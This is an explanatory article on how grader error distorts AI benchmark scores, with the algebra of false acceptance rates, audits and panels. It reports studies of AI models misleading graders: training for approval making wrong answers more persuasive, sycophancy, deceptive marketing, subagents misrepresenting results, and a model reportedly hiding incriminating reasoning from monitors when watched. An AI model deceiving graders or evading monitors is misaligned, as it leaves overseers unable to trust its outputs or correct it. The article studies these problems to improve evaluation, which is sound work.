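Experts may instead find AI errors harder to catch than those in the journal trials. People planted those errors, and one of them, biased randomisation, is a textbook flaw. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that AI systems make mistakes unlike those people make. If so, experts' experience with human errors will help them less with a model's, whether or not the model is trying to deceive them.

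No experiment in this section involved a strong AI model trying to persuade experts of a wrong answer in their own field. The radiologists saw a number with no supporting argument, and the mathematicians read proofs that a model had not written to mislead them. The results show that experts often miss errors even when nobody argues for them, and that experience helps. They don't show how much experience would still help if a capable model argued for the wrong answer.

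## Calculating what the gap does to a score

A benchmark score based on human grading is the share of a model's answers that graders accepted, including wrong answers they accepted and excluding correct ones they rejected. If we know the hit rate (h) and the false acceptance rate (f), we can calculate how far the score is from the true share of correct answers. The scores and rates in this section are illustrations, except where a named study measured them.

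### The score equation

Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and graders accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. They accept 72 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, so the model scores 76%. In general, if p is the true share of correct answers, the score is

S = p × h + (1 − p) × f

An organiser knows S and wants p. The equation can also be written S = f + p × (h − f), which gives

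p = (S − f) / (h − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on screening tests, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The test detects 94.1% of infections (its h) and wrongly flags 3.1% of uninfected people (its f). The corrected estimate is 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false.

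A raw score is too high when the wrong answers that graders accept outnumber the correct answers they reject. This happens when p is below f / (f + 1 − h); above that threshold, the score is too low. With h at 90%, the threshold is 67% if f is 20% and 80% if f is 40%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* about AI judges, the language models that many developers now use in place of human graders. Most recent work on scoring with imperfect graders is about AI judges, but the algebra is the same for people.

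### From two values of f to a range

If an organiser has measured f in both the typical and the adversarial condition but doesn't know which value is closer to the truth for a particular model, the two values give a range for p. The table assumes that h is 90%.

| Score S | p if f is 20% | p if f is 40% | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 76% | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
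| 60% | 57% | 40% | 17 points |
| 45% | 36% | 10% | 26 points |

The range widens as the score falls because f affects only wrong answers, and a model with a lower score has more of them. The width is

(h − S) × (f₂ − f₁) / ((h − f₁) × (h − f₂))

where f₁ is the typical rate and f₂ the adversarial one. For given graders, everything here is fixed except h − S, so the width grows in proportion to how far the score is below h. A model that scores 90% must have got everything right if h is exactly 90%, whichever f applies. In practice h is uncertain too, so the range never shrinks to nothing.

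The smaller the denominator h − f, the more an error in the score affects the estimate of p. If graders accept 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, every model scores between 80% and 90%, and a one-point error in the score becomes a ten-point error in p. If f reaches h, every model gets the same score, so p can't be estimated from it.

A perfect score can hide this problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of work by AI agents in which an AI judge reported no failures. Either the agents had made no mistakes or the judge couldn't detect them, and the paper argues that nobody could put a limit on the true failure rate without independent human checks.

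The equation also rules out some values. If h is above f, the score must lie between them, apart from sampling error. A model that scores 35% can't have been graded by people who accept 40% of its wrong answers, because the correction would give a p of −10%. Edwards and colleagues advise dropping such combinations from the range, since an impossible result means the assumed h or f doesn't fit the data. A low score therefore gives some protection, because f can't be higher than the score.

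### How a less accurate model can rank first

Suppose model A gets 70% of its answers right, and graders accept 20% of its wrong answers (f = 20%). Model B gets 65% right, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, and graders accept 40% of them (f = 40%). If graders accept 90% of correct answers from either model, A scores 69% and B scores 72.5%, even though B is less accurate.

B scores higher than A once B's f passes 30%, ten points above A's. A difference of that size is realistic, since training for human approval raised f by 18 to 24 points in Wen and colleagues' experiment and hardly changed correctness.

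The correction needs a separate f for each model. If both models have the same f, the correction divides the difference between their scores by h − f, which makes the difference larger but never reverses it. With f set at 20% for both, B's lead grows from 3.5 points to 5, although B is actually 5 points behind.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case using AI judges and multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (h − f was 0.09), but did much better with Qwen's (0.38). Giving each model its own error rates removed the false confidence,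 but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Checking whether two models can share error rates doesn't guarantee a reliable comparison either. Fiedler found no significant difference in h − f between the two models on mathematics questions, where they were practically tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind. When two models are this close, even a small difference in how well graders catch their mistakes can determine which one appears to win.

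Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing error rates. They show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased even when the share of correct answers differs between the benchmark and the answers used to measure h and f. This helps because a grading test often has half its answers wrong and a benchmark doesn't. But their proof assumes that a verdict depends, on average, only on whether the answer is correct, not on which set it came from. An adversarial gap violates this assumption, because graders treat one set of wrong answers differently from another.

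### Adding sampling error

So far the example has treated S, h and f as exact, but all three come from samples. Suppose the score is based on n answers, h on m₁ answers known to be correct, and f on m₀ answers known to be wrong. If the samples are independent, the standard error of p is approximately

√[ S(1 − S)/n + p²h(1 − h)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (h − f)

Suppose a model scores 76% on 500 answers, and h and f are each measured on 100 answers. If f is 20%, p is 80%, with a margin of error of about 9 points (1.96 standard errors). If f is 40%, p is 72%, with a margin of nearly 13 points. A margin calculated from the score alone would be under 4 points. Grading more of the model's answers narrows the margin only a little, because when f is 40%, the errors in h and f alone produce a margin of 10 points.

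Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with an h of 90% and an f of 30%. Intervals calculated without accounting for the judge's errors almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled out. When the calculation accounted for those errors and for the uncertainty in measuring them, the intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

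The measurement of h matters more than one might expect. In the example with f at 40%, the uncertainty in h contributes more to the variance than the uncertainty in f, because most of the model's answers are correct. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the best split of a fixed number of test answers between correct and wrong ones:

m₁ : m₀ = p√(h(1 − h)) : (1 − p)√(f(1 − f))

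For this example it gives about 61% correct answers and 39% wrong. An organiser who mainly wants to measure the adversarial gap should still collect more wrong answers.

Small samples can make the corrected estimate very imprecise. In the HIV survey, the estimate of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with an infection rate near zero or several times the estimate. Much of that uncertainty comes from the test's false positive rate, which the validation study measured on only 32 uninfected people.

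The formula assumes that verdicts are independent. A bootstrap is safer when the same grader or question contributes many verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used one to correct an AI system's decisions about whether pairs of review comments made the same point. The procedure draws a new set of papers at random, allowing repeats, and new values of h and f that reflect the uncertainty in measuring them. It then applies the correction, repeats the whole process 10,000 times and reports the middle 95% of the results. For human graders, the organiser would resample graders and questions in the same way.

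### Checking a sample of the verdicts

An organiser can avoid choosing between the typical and adversarial f by auditing the verdicts. The organiser takes one random sample of the answers graders accepted and another of those they rejected, then checks both by a method that doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer is. Depending on the task, the organiser could run a program on tests the model hasn't seen, check a proof by computer, or have someone solve the problem without seeing the model's answer. These methods are too slow or expensive to use on every answer, but they may be practical for two hundred.

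Suppose the score is 76%, and the audit finds that 12% of accepted answers are wrong and 25% of rejected answers are right. For every 100 answers, that gives:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 66.9 | 9.1 | 76 |
| Rejected | 6.0 | 18.0 | 24 |
| Total | 72.9 | 27.1 | 100 |

So p is about 73%. Graders accepted 9.1 of the 27.1 wrong answers, so f is about 34%, and h works out to 92%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the model was trying to mislead anyone. If it was, the wrong answers that fooled graders are among the accepted answers, and the audit samples them along with the honest mistakes.

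The organiser has to sample both accepted and rejected answers. Auditing only the accepted ones would show that 12% of them are wrong, but p could be anywhere from 67%, if every rejected answer is wrong, to 91%, if every rejected answer is right. The sample from each group must also be random. If auditors choose answers that look suspicious, they will miss persuasive mistakes and overstate how often clumsy ones fool graders.

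Checking 200 answers, divided between the piles in proportion to their size, would estimate p, the model's accuracy, with a margin of error of about 5 points. In the earlier example with f at 40%, using 200 answers to measure h and f gave a margin of at least 10 points. But the audit's estimate of f, which measures how gullible the graders are, is much less precise. With 152 checks in the accepted pile, f could be anywhere from about 22% to 42% from the sampling error in that pile alone.

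Choi and colleagues tested this kind of audit by hiding most of an answer key and estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy, which was 80.5%. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence instead of by a grader's verdict. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size and 4.6 points when they sampled every group equally. Their groups differed greatly in size. With only two groups, containing 76% and 24% of the answers, equal samples would do nearly as well as proportional ones.

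They also compared auditing a model's answers directly with using the same kind of checks to measure an AI judge's h and f. Measuring the judge took fewer checks in only 6 of 56 pairings of model and judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, 84% of its verdicts were right, but measuring its error rates would have taken four times as many checks as a direct audit. For our graders, the same formula gives about 1.3 times as many checks as a direct audit if f is 20% and 2.5 times as many if f is 40%, even when the organiser can have unlimited answers graded for free.

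Audit results apply only to the model whose answers were audited. The 12% false-trust figure changes with the share of correct answers, even when h and f stay the same. The formulas in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* would give 35% for the same graders if only 40% of a model's answers were correct.

The weakest part of an audit is the check itself. If the auditors are experts reading the same persuasive text, they may make the same mistakes as the graders. If they notice only half of the wrong answers in the accepted pile, they will report that 6% of the pile is wrong instead of 12%, and p will come out at 77% instead of 73%. That would seem to independently confirm the raw score of 76%.

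### Why panels help least against persuasive errors

Organisers often ask several people to grade each answer and take the majority verdict. If three graders decide independently and each has the same false acceptance rate f, the majority accepts a wrong answer when all three do (f³) or exactly two do (3f²(1 − f)). The total is

f of the panel = 3f² − 2f³

The same formula applies to h. The table gives the results for independent graders, along with results for a larger panel and for a rule that all three graders must accept an answer.

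| | One grader | Majority of three | Majority of nine | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, h = 90% | 90% | 97% | over 99% | 73% |
| Wrong answers, f = 20% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong answers, f = 40% | 40% | 35% | 27% | 6% |
| Wrong answers, f = 60% | 60% | 65% | 73% | 22% |

A majority vote of three graders halves an f of 20% but barely reduces one of 40%. When f is above 50%, majority voting raises it, because most graders are wrong and adding more makes the wrong verdict more likely. A panel that works well on ordinary mistakes may therefore offer little protection in the adversarial condition. Requiring all three graders to accept an answer gives much more protection, but it also rejects 27% of correct answers.

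Real graders do even worse than this, because some wrong answers fool most graders. Suppose f is 40% on average, but half of the wrong answers fool 10% of graders and the other half fool 70%. A majority of three accepts 3% of the first half and 78% of the second, or 41% overall. The panel catches more of the mistakes that most graders already catch but misses more of the ones that are hard to spot, so it does no better than a single grader.

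Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes cost a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct verdict was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

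where r is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes. The denominator is the same factor that raised the number of verdicts needed for a grading test. With r at 0.39, nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent voting. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

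People did better on this measure, with ten human verdicts worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. But Kohli defined the correct verdict as whatever most people said, so a mistake that most people share doesn't count as a mistake. Persuasive wrong answers are written to cause such mistakes, so ten human verdicts on them could be worth far fewer independent ones.

An earlier study, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), has a similar limitation. Three people evaluated the work of AI agents, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus. Their majority vote before the discussion differed from that consensus only 6% of the time. This shows that voting removes individual mistakes, but if all three were fooled by the same error, it would have remained in the consensus.

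*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that correlations between pairs of models, averaged or not, can't determine how often every model in a group is wrong together. An organiser who wants to know how often a whole panel fails has to measure it, by giving the panel answers known to be wrong and counting how many pass.

### The agent score difference

When someone wants to compare grading protocols and has no particular model to score, they need a measure that doesn't depend on how often the model is right. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose one for protocols in which a less capable judge supervises a more capable AI, which they call the agent. They define the agent score difference as

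ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥

Here p⊤ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p⊥ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. The score is the difference between their natural logs, which is about 0.29 if p⊤ is 0.8 and p⊥ is 0.6. A score of zero means that an agent persuades the judge equally well of either answer.

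Sudhir and colleagues object to using the judge's accuracy because it rewards trusting an honest model. In their hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, the judge believes whatever the agent chooses to say, like the grader who accepts every answer unread. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of grade-school maths problems, so a judge who trusted it would look accurate, but the agent score difference would be zero.

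For accept-or-reject verdicts, p⊤ corresponds to h and p⊥ to f. The logarithmic version is hard to use here because a single rejection gives the logarithm of zero. Sudhir and colleagues also give a squared-error version, which they used for their results. As printed, it simplifies to 2(p⊤ − p⊥), which averages to 2(h − f) over accept-or-reject verdicts.

The difference h − f is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction, so a small value magnifies every error in the score. It is also how much more often people approve a correct answer than a wrong one. If developers reward a model for acceptance, this difference is the strength of its incentive to be right. Fiedler calls the same quantity Youden's J, and Choi and colleagues call it the discrimination gap. If h stays the same, moving from the typical to the adversarial condition reduces h − f by the adversarial gap.

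The logarithmic version depends on the ratio of the two probabilities rather than their difference. Judges who give 0.9 and 0.6 get the same logarithmic score as judges who give 0.3 and 0.2. For correcting a benchmark score, the first group is three times as good, because its probabilities differ by 0.3 and the second group's differ by 0.1.

In Sudhir and colleagues' own experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged 100 of the maths problems under several protocols. On the squared-error version, which has a maximum of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. Reading a single argument scored 1.23, almost the same as reading none (1.24). Consultancy, where the judge could question one agent, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. Halving the consultancy scores gives an h − f of between 0.14 and 0.18, which would magnify an error in a score five to seven times. The experiment was small and its judge was a weak model, so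 these figures are weak evidence about human graders. They are also averages, and Sudhir and colleagues leave the worst case to future work.

### Scores based on comparisons

Some benchmarks ask people which of two answers is better and report how often each model wins. When one answer is right and the other wrong, h and f add up to 100%, as they do in a debate, so a single error rate describes the grader. But that rate can depend on which model wrote the wrong answer.

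In the earlier example, models A and B are right 70% and 65% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, A alone is right on 24.5% of questions and B alone on 19.5%. On the other 56%, both are right or both are wrong. If graders split those evenly and always prefer a right answer to a wrong one, A wins 52.5% of comparisons. If they instead prefer A's wrong answers to B's right ones 20% of the time, and B's wrong answers to A's right ones 40% of the time, A wins only 46.6%. B's advantage would grow if it also won more than half of the comparisons in which both answers are wrong, as a more persuasive model probably would.

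A win rate also doesn't show how often either model is right. Two models can split their comparisons evenly whether both are nearly always right or both are nearly always wrong.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also works for win rates. Lee and colleagues used it to bring an AI judge's verdicts closer to people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. They treated those votes as the ground truth, so if a persuasive wrong answer won the votes, the corrected score would reproduce the voters' mistake.

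Many leaderboards convert comparisons into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and treats the difference between two competitors' strengths as the log-odds that the stronger one wins. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that inconsistent verdicts on close pairs are expected and average out, whereas errors on pairs that are far apart compress the scale and make the ranking worse. For example, a competitor that should win 90% of its comparisons with another has a lead of 2.2. If graders reverse 20% of their verdicts at random, it wins only 74% and its lead falls to about 1.0.

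Comparison data alone can't show whether a model is winning on quality or presentation, no matter how many comparisons are collected. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a model with better answers and one with longer, more elaborate answers can produce the same record of wins. Separating the two effects requires either an assumption about how much presentation affects graders' choices or some answers whose quality has been established another way. The paper found a strong preference for length in cheap AI judges and none in the most capable ones, so it recommends testing each judge separately.

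## Deciding which accuracy figure applies to a current model

Anyone correcting a model's score for grading mistakes has to choose either the typical or the adversarial false acceptance rate (f), or accept the range between them.

One view is that only the adversarial figure applies, because developers train and select models for approval, so the mistakes that remain are the ones graders miss, even if nobody meant to produce them. This view depends on how much training for approval raises f. The opposing view is that a model's answer is nearly always an attempt at the correct one, so a rate measured on deliberate falsehoods makes the model's score look less trustworthy than it is. That view depends on how rarely models deliberately argue for wrong answers.

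### Does training for approval make mistakes harder to catch?

The best-known evidence that it does is the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training raised f by 18 to 24 percentage points and hardly changed correctness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute that ordinary training would do this, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

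The passages in the reading task average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut them off after fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was not given the passage at all. Neither it nor the model being trained could identify the right answers, so the only way to increase the reward was to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

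They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the choice of model or prompt mattered too. They repeated only one of the two reading experiments and did not repeat any of the grading by people.

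The critics object less to the programming experiment. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique with a reply from the original researchers, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

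Wen and colleagues reply that many developers can't afford to train on long inputs. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate graders who have no time to check a long text. The second point is only partly convincing, because a hurried grader can still look up a quotation, as the people in their study could.

The dispute doesn't change the finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. But the experiment is weak evidence about standard training, because its reward for the reading task could hardly depend on correctness. In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, and the resulting model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

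A model can also become more accurate and harder to grade at the same time. In the repaired experiment, the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, but nobody measured f, the share of wrong answers that graders accept. If f had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original version, graders would have accepted about 20 wrong answers per 100 answers, down from 24. Correcting the model's score with the old f would still have overstated its accuracy.

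There is also evidence from a released product, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the model told a user who felt like a god and a prophet that they were "stepping into something very big". *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) connects such behaviour to an earlier finding that human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data lead to this kind of drift.

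Chandna and colleagues accept that training models on users' reactions has misled people in practice. They distinguish this from training on the verdicts of paid annotators, who have instructions to follow and no personal stake in the answer. A score based on users' votes is therefore more exposed to this problem than one based on paid annotators' verdicts.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Because the audiences weren't human, the experiment can't show how often people would have believed the claims.

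### How often models knowingly argue for wrong answers

OpenAI published the rate at which an automatic monitor flagged signs of deception in the written reasoning of o1-preview, a model from 2024. According to Futurism, the monitor flagged 0.8% of responses. The model's system card, quoted in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, defines deceiving a user as knowingly giving them incorrect information or omitting crucial information in a way that could lead to a false belief.

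That figure is a share of all responses, while f is a share of only the wrong ones, so f can be much larger. Assuming every flagged response was wrong, deliberate errors made up 8% of the model's mistakes if it was wrong 10% of the time, and 40% if it was wrong 2% of the time. The adversarial figure therefore matters more if a model's honest mistakes become rarer while its rate of deception stays the same.

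If d is the share of wrong answers that the model knowingly defends, the rate for the whole mixture is

f = (1 − d) × f₁ + d × f₂

where f₁ is the typical rate and f₂ the adversarial one. With rates of 20% and 40%, f is 21.6% when d is 8% and 28% when d is 40%. If the model scores 76% and graders accept 90% of correct answers, its corrected accuracy is about 80% in the first case and 77% in the second. On these assumptions, using the typical figure alone would do little harm.

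Measuring d for a current model is difficult. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can count only the deception that appears there. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can deliberately manipulate its written reasoning to hide incriminating information and seems more likely to do so when it suspects someone is watching. It can also solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour without writing down any reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's control over its written reasoning makes that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of its alignment.

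A rate comparable to the 0.8% is hard to find for a 2026 model, and a monitor used to measure one would probably miss some cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Independent evidence gives some support to the more optimistic view. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents six days to answer research questions from two unpublished papers. They then read the agents' code and the record of the model's outputs and found no significant attempt to win a better verdict by hiding or misrepresenting results. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the data didn't support them. In five cases a subagent made up or misrepresented a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught all five. These findings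 come from very few runs, mostly with one model.

Preference training by itself also shows little sign of making models deceive on purpose. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant difference in how often preference-trained and other versions of open models faked their answers, although it compared only six versions.

But a mistake can persuade a grader whether or not it was deliberate. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had trained to deliberately write flawed programs, but did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. One explanation is that nothing inside the second model marked its wrong answers as false.

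Both views put too much weight on intent. The most relevant f is the rate at which graders accept the current model's own mistakes, because it includes the effects of training, selection and any deliberate deception. A typical figure measured on an older model can be too low even if the new model never lies. The adversarial figure is a substitute when nobody has measured the current rate, or when the developer will keep training against the same graders.

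### Questions to ask about a score

The choice depends mainly on whether the developer trained or selected the model on approval from similar graders. If so, the adversarial figure is safer. Selection can happen without training. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can cheaply generate many AI-written papers, submit them all for blind review and report only the acceptances. A typical figure from a recent model is more reasonable when both the kind of grader and the kind of task are new to the model, because it has had less chance to adapt.

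The choice also depends on whether graders can check the answer in a way its argument can't influence, such as by running a program, measuring something or using a proof checker. Such a check makes the typical and adversarial rates nearly equal, but only if it is thorough. The model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to write wrong programs that passed the graders' simple tests.

If graders can only read, the way the answer is presented matters more. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) was very high among people shown only arguments for an AI's answer and lowest among those shown arguments for and against it. A benchmark that shows graders a one-sided explanation should therefore have a higher f.

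If someone has audited the answers that graders accepted, there is no need to choose between the two figures. An audit of rejected answers is easily mistaken for this. It can show that graders were too strict, but it misses every wrong answer that fooled them, because they accepted those answers.

Without an audit, the adversarial figure is useful only if the adversary was about as capable as the model being scored. In 2023, human graders accepted only 13% of GPT-4's deliberately wrong answers because the answers were unconvincing. A 2026 model's unintentional mistakes could easily be more convincing, so an acceptance rate measured with a weak adversary can be too low even for the typical condition.

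### Why agreement between graders is not accuracy

Organisers often report the rate at which two graders agree, because it requires no answer key. If two graders give opposite verdicts on the same answer, one of them is wrong. Agreement of 71% therefore means that at least 14.5% of verdicts are wrong, and average accuracy is at most 85.5%.

Agreement between two people sets no useful lower limit on their accuracy, because they can agree on a mistake. If they were wrong every time they agreed, their average accuracy would be 14.5%. If their mistakes were independent and equally frequent, each would be right about 82% of the time. The 82% figure depends on that independence, which a persuasive wrong answer undermines.

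If two independent graders each have a 50% chance of accepting an ordinary mistake, they agree half the time. If each has a 90% chance of accepting a persuasive mistake, they agree 82% of the time, although each is right only 10% of the time. An organiser who looks only at agreement would conclude that grading had improved.

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, two people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with actual correctness. If correctness were the only thing linking two graders' verdicts, the correlation between them would be 0.49 squared, or 0.24. The rest must come from something else the graders share, and one likely source is their reliance on similar simple tests.

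Agreement can also look high by chance. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. These figures are consistent if each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Committees accepting a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, which is not much lower than the observed rate of about 75%.

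### Four recent results

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from OpenAI's benchmark of the same name, in which professionals compare AI-produced work with a human expert's. The table also lists Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), and public leaderboards, where users vote for the better of two answers. None of these seems to have a published test in which the same graders judged deliberately wrong answers.

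| Result | Who grades | Agreement reported | Which f to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in the same occupation | 70.8% | The range between typical and adversarial |
| Public preference leaderboards | Anonymous users | None from ordinary votes | Adversarial |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Researchers who had studied the same question | None, with one review per paper | Neither, because they accepted nothing |
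| OpenAI's ten mathematical results | A proof checker, and people who read the statements | Not needed for the proofs | Neither, for the proofs |

In GDPval, graders saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They took 109 minutes on average to review a task that an expert needed 404 minutes to complete. That is enough time to recalculate a total or check a source, but not to redo the whole task. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

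Graders also considered style and layout. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its appearance and GPT-5 for its accuracy. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, mostly its formatting, its win rate rose by 5 points. Clients care about layout too, so rewarding it isn't necessarily a grading mistake. But a win rate doesn't show how often graders missed a wrong number in an attractive document.

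The 70.8% agreement figure includes half credit for cases where one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. If accuracy is scored the same way, the limit derived above still applies, and accuracy can't exceed about 85%. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a human's, so agreement will probably fall as models improve.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other professionals to re-examine a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of those ratings, the second professional preferred the model's work, which the researchers say roughly matches the usual level of disagreement. They don't report re-examining its wins. If a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, reversing 23% of its losses would add about 14 wins, but reversing 23% of its wins would remove about 9. Checking only the losses can make the model look better, and it can't reveal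 wins that depended on a hidden mistake.

The paper doesn't show whether developers had trained these models on approval from similar professionals. Since graders could check some of the work and nobody audited the wins, it is safest to use the range between the two values of f.

The adversarial figure applies most clearly to public leaderboards. Wen and colleagues note that companies use leaderboard votes to train, evaluate and advertise their models, and that the voters are often untrained and anonymous, and often spend as little as a minute on a comparison. One of the rewards that raised f in their experiment came from votes on Chatbot Arena.

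Ordinary votes don't show how often voters agree, because users write their own questions and usually nobody else votes on the same pair of answers. An organiser could measure agreement by showing stored pairs to several people. It would be more useful to include questions with known answers and count how often a well-defended wrong answer wins. Many prompts, such as requests for a poem, have no right answer, and for those a vote is a reasonable measure of what people like.

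In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, researchers graded two papers, each written by an AI agent on a question its graders had spent months studying. They scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and were confident in both verdicts. These graders knew far more about the questions than most reviewers would, so we might expect them to have a low f. But the experiment can't show whether they do, because a grader who rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

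For the same reason, f can't have inflated the result. The hit rate (h) may have been low, though, because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to matter, and released the reviews and one of the two papers so that others can judge.

AI reviewers had also criticised the drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish the AI reviewers' accuracy either. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and developers have since released stronger models. If Kirgis and colleagues begin accepting papers from those models, f will start to matter.

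OpenAI's ten results came from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. People worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated each one into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Persuasive writing has no effect on a proof checker, so that part of the work has no gap between the typical and adversarial rates.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript. Polu (2022) acknowledged such an error in a proof that OpenAI had published. The formal version of the problem used f where it should have used g, which made the problem much easier, so the proof was valid but proved the wrong statement. Comparing two statements is usually much less work than checking a long proof, so graders should do it more accurately, though a subtly wrong definition could still mislead them.

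Formal checking also can't establish that a result is new. Scientific American reports that experts say two of the most exciting of the ten results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve, so even if all the proofs are correct, readers can learn little from them about how often the model succeeds.

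In October 2026 OpenAI released more manuscripts, only some of which had formally checked proofs. For the rest, readers depend on experts to work through the argument. Unless someone audits those by another method, the adversarial figure is the more cautious choice, particularly if OpenAI selected the manuscripts because its own reviewers found them convincing.

Such a collection could also help measure how accurate the experts are. To measure h, an organiser could hide the formal proofs, give experts only the written arguments and count how many of the correct ones they accept. To measure f, the organiser would need manuscripts in which trying to formalise the proof had exposed a real gap, and others that a strong model had written to hide one.
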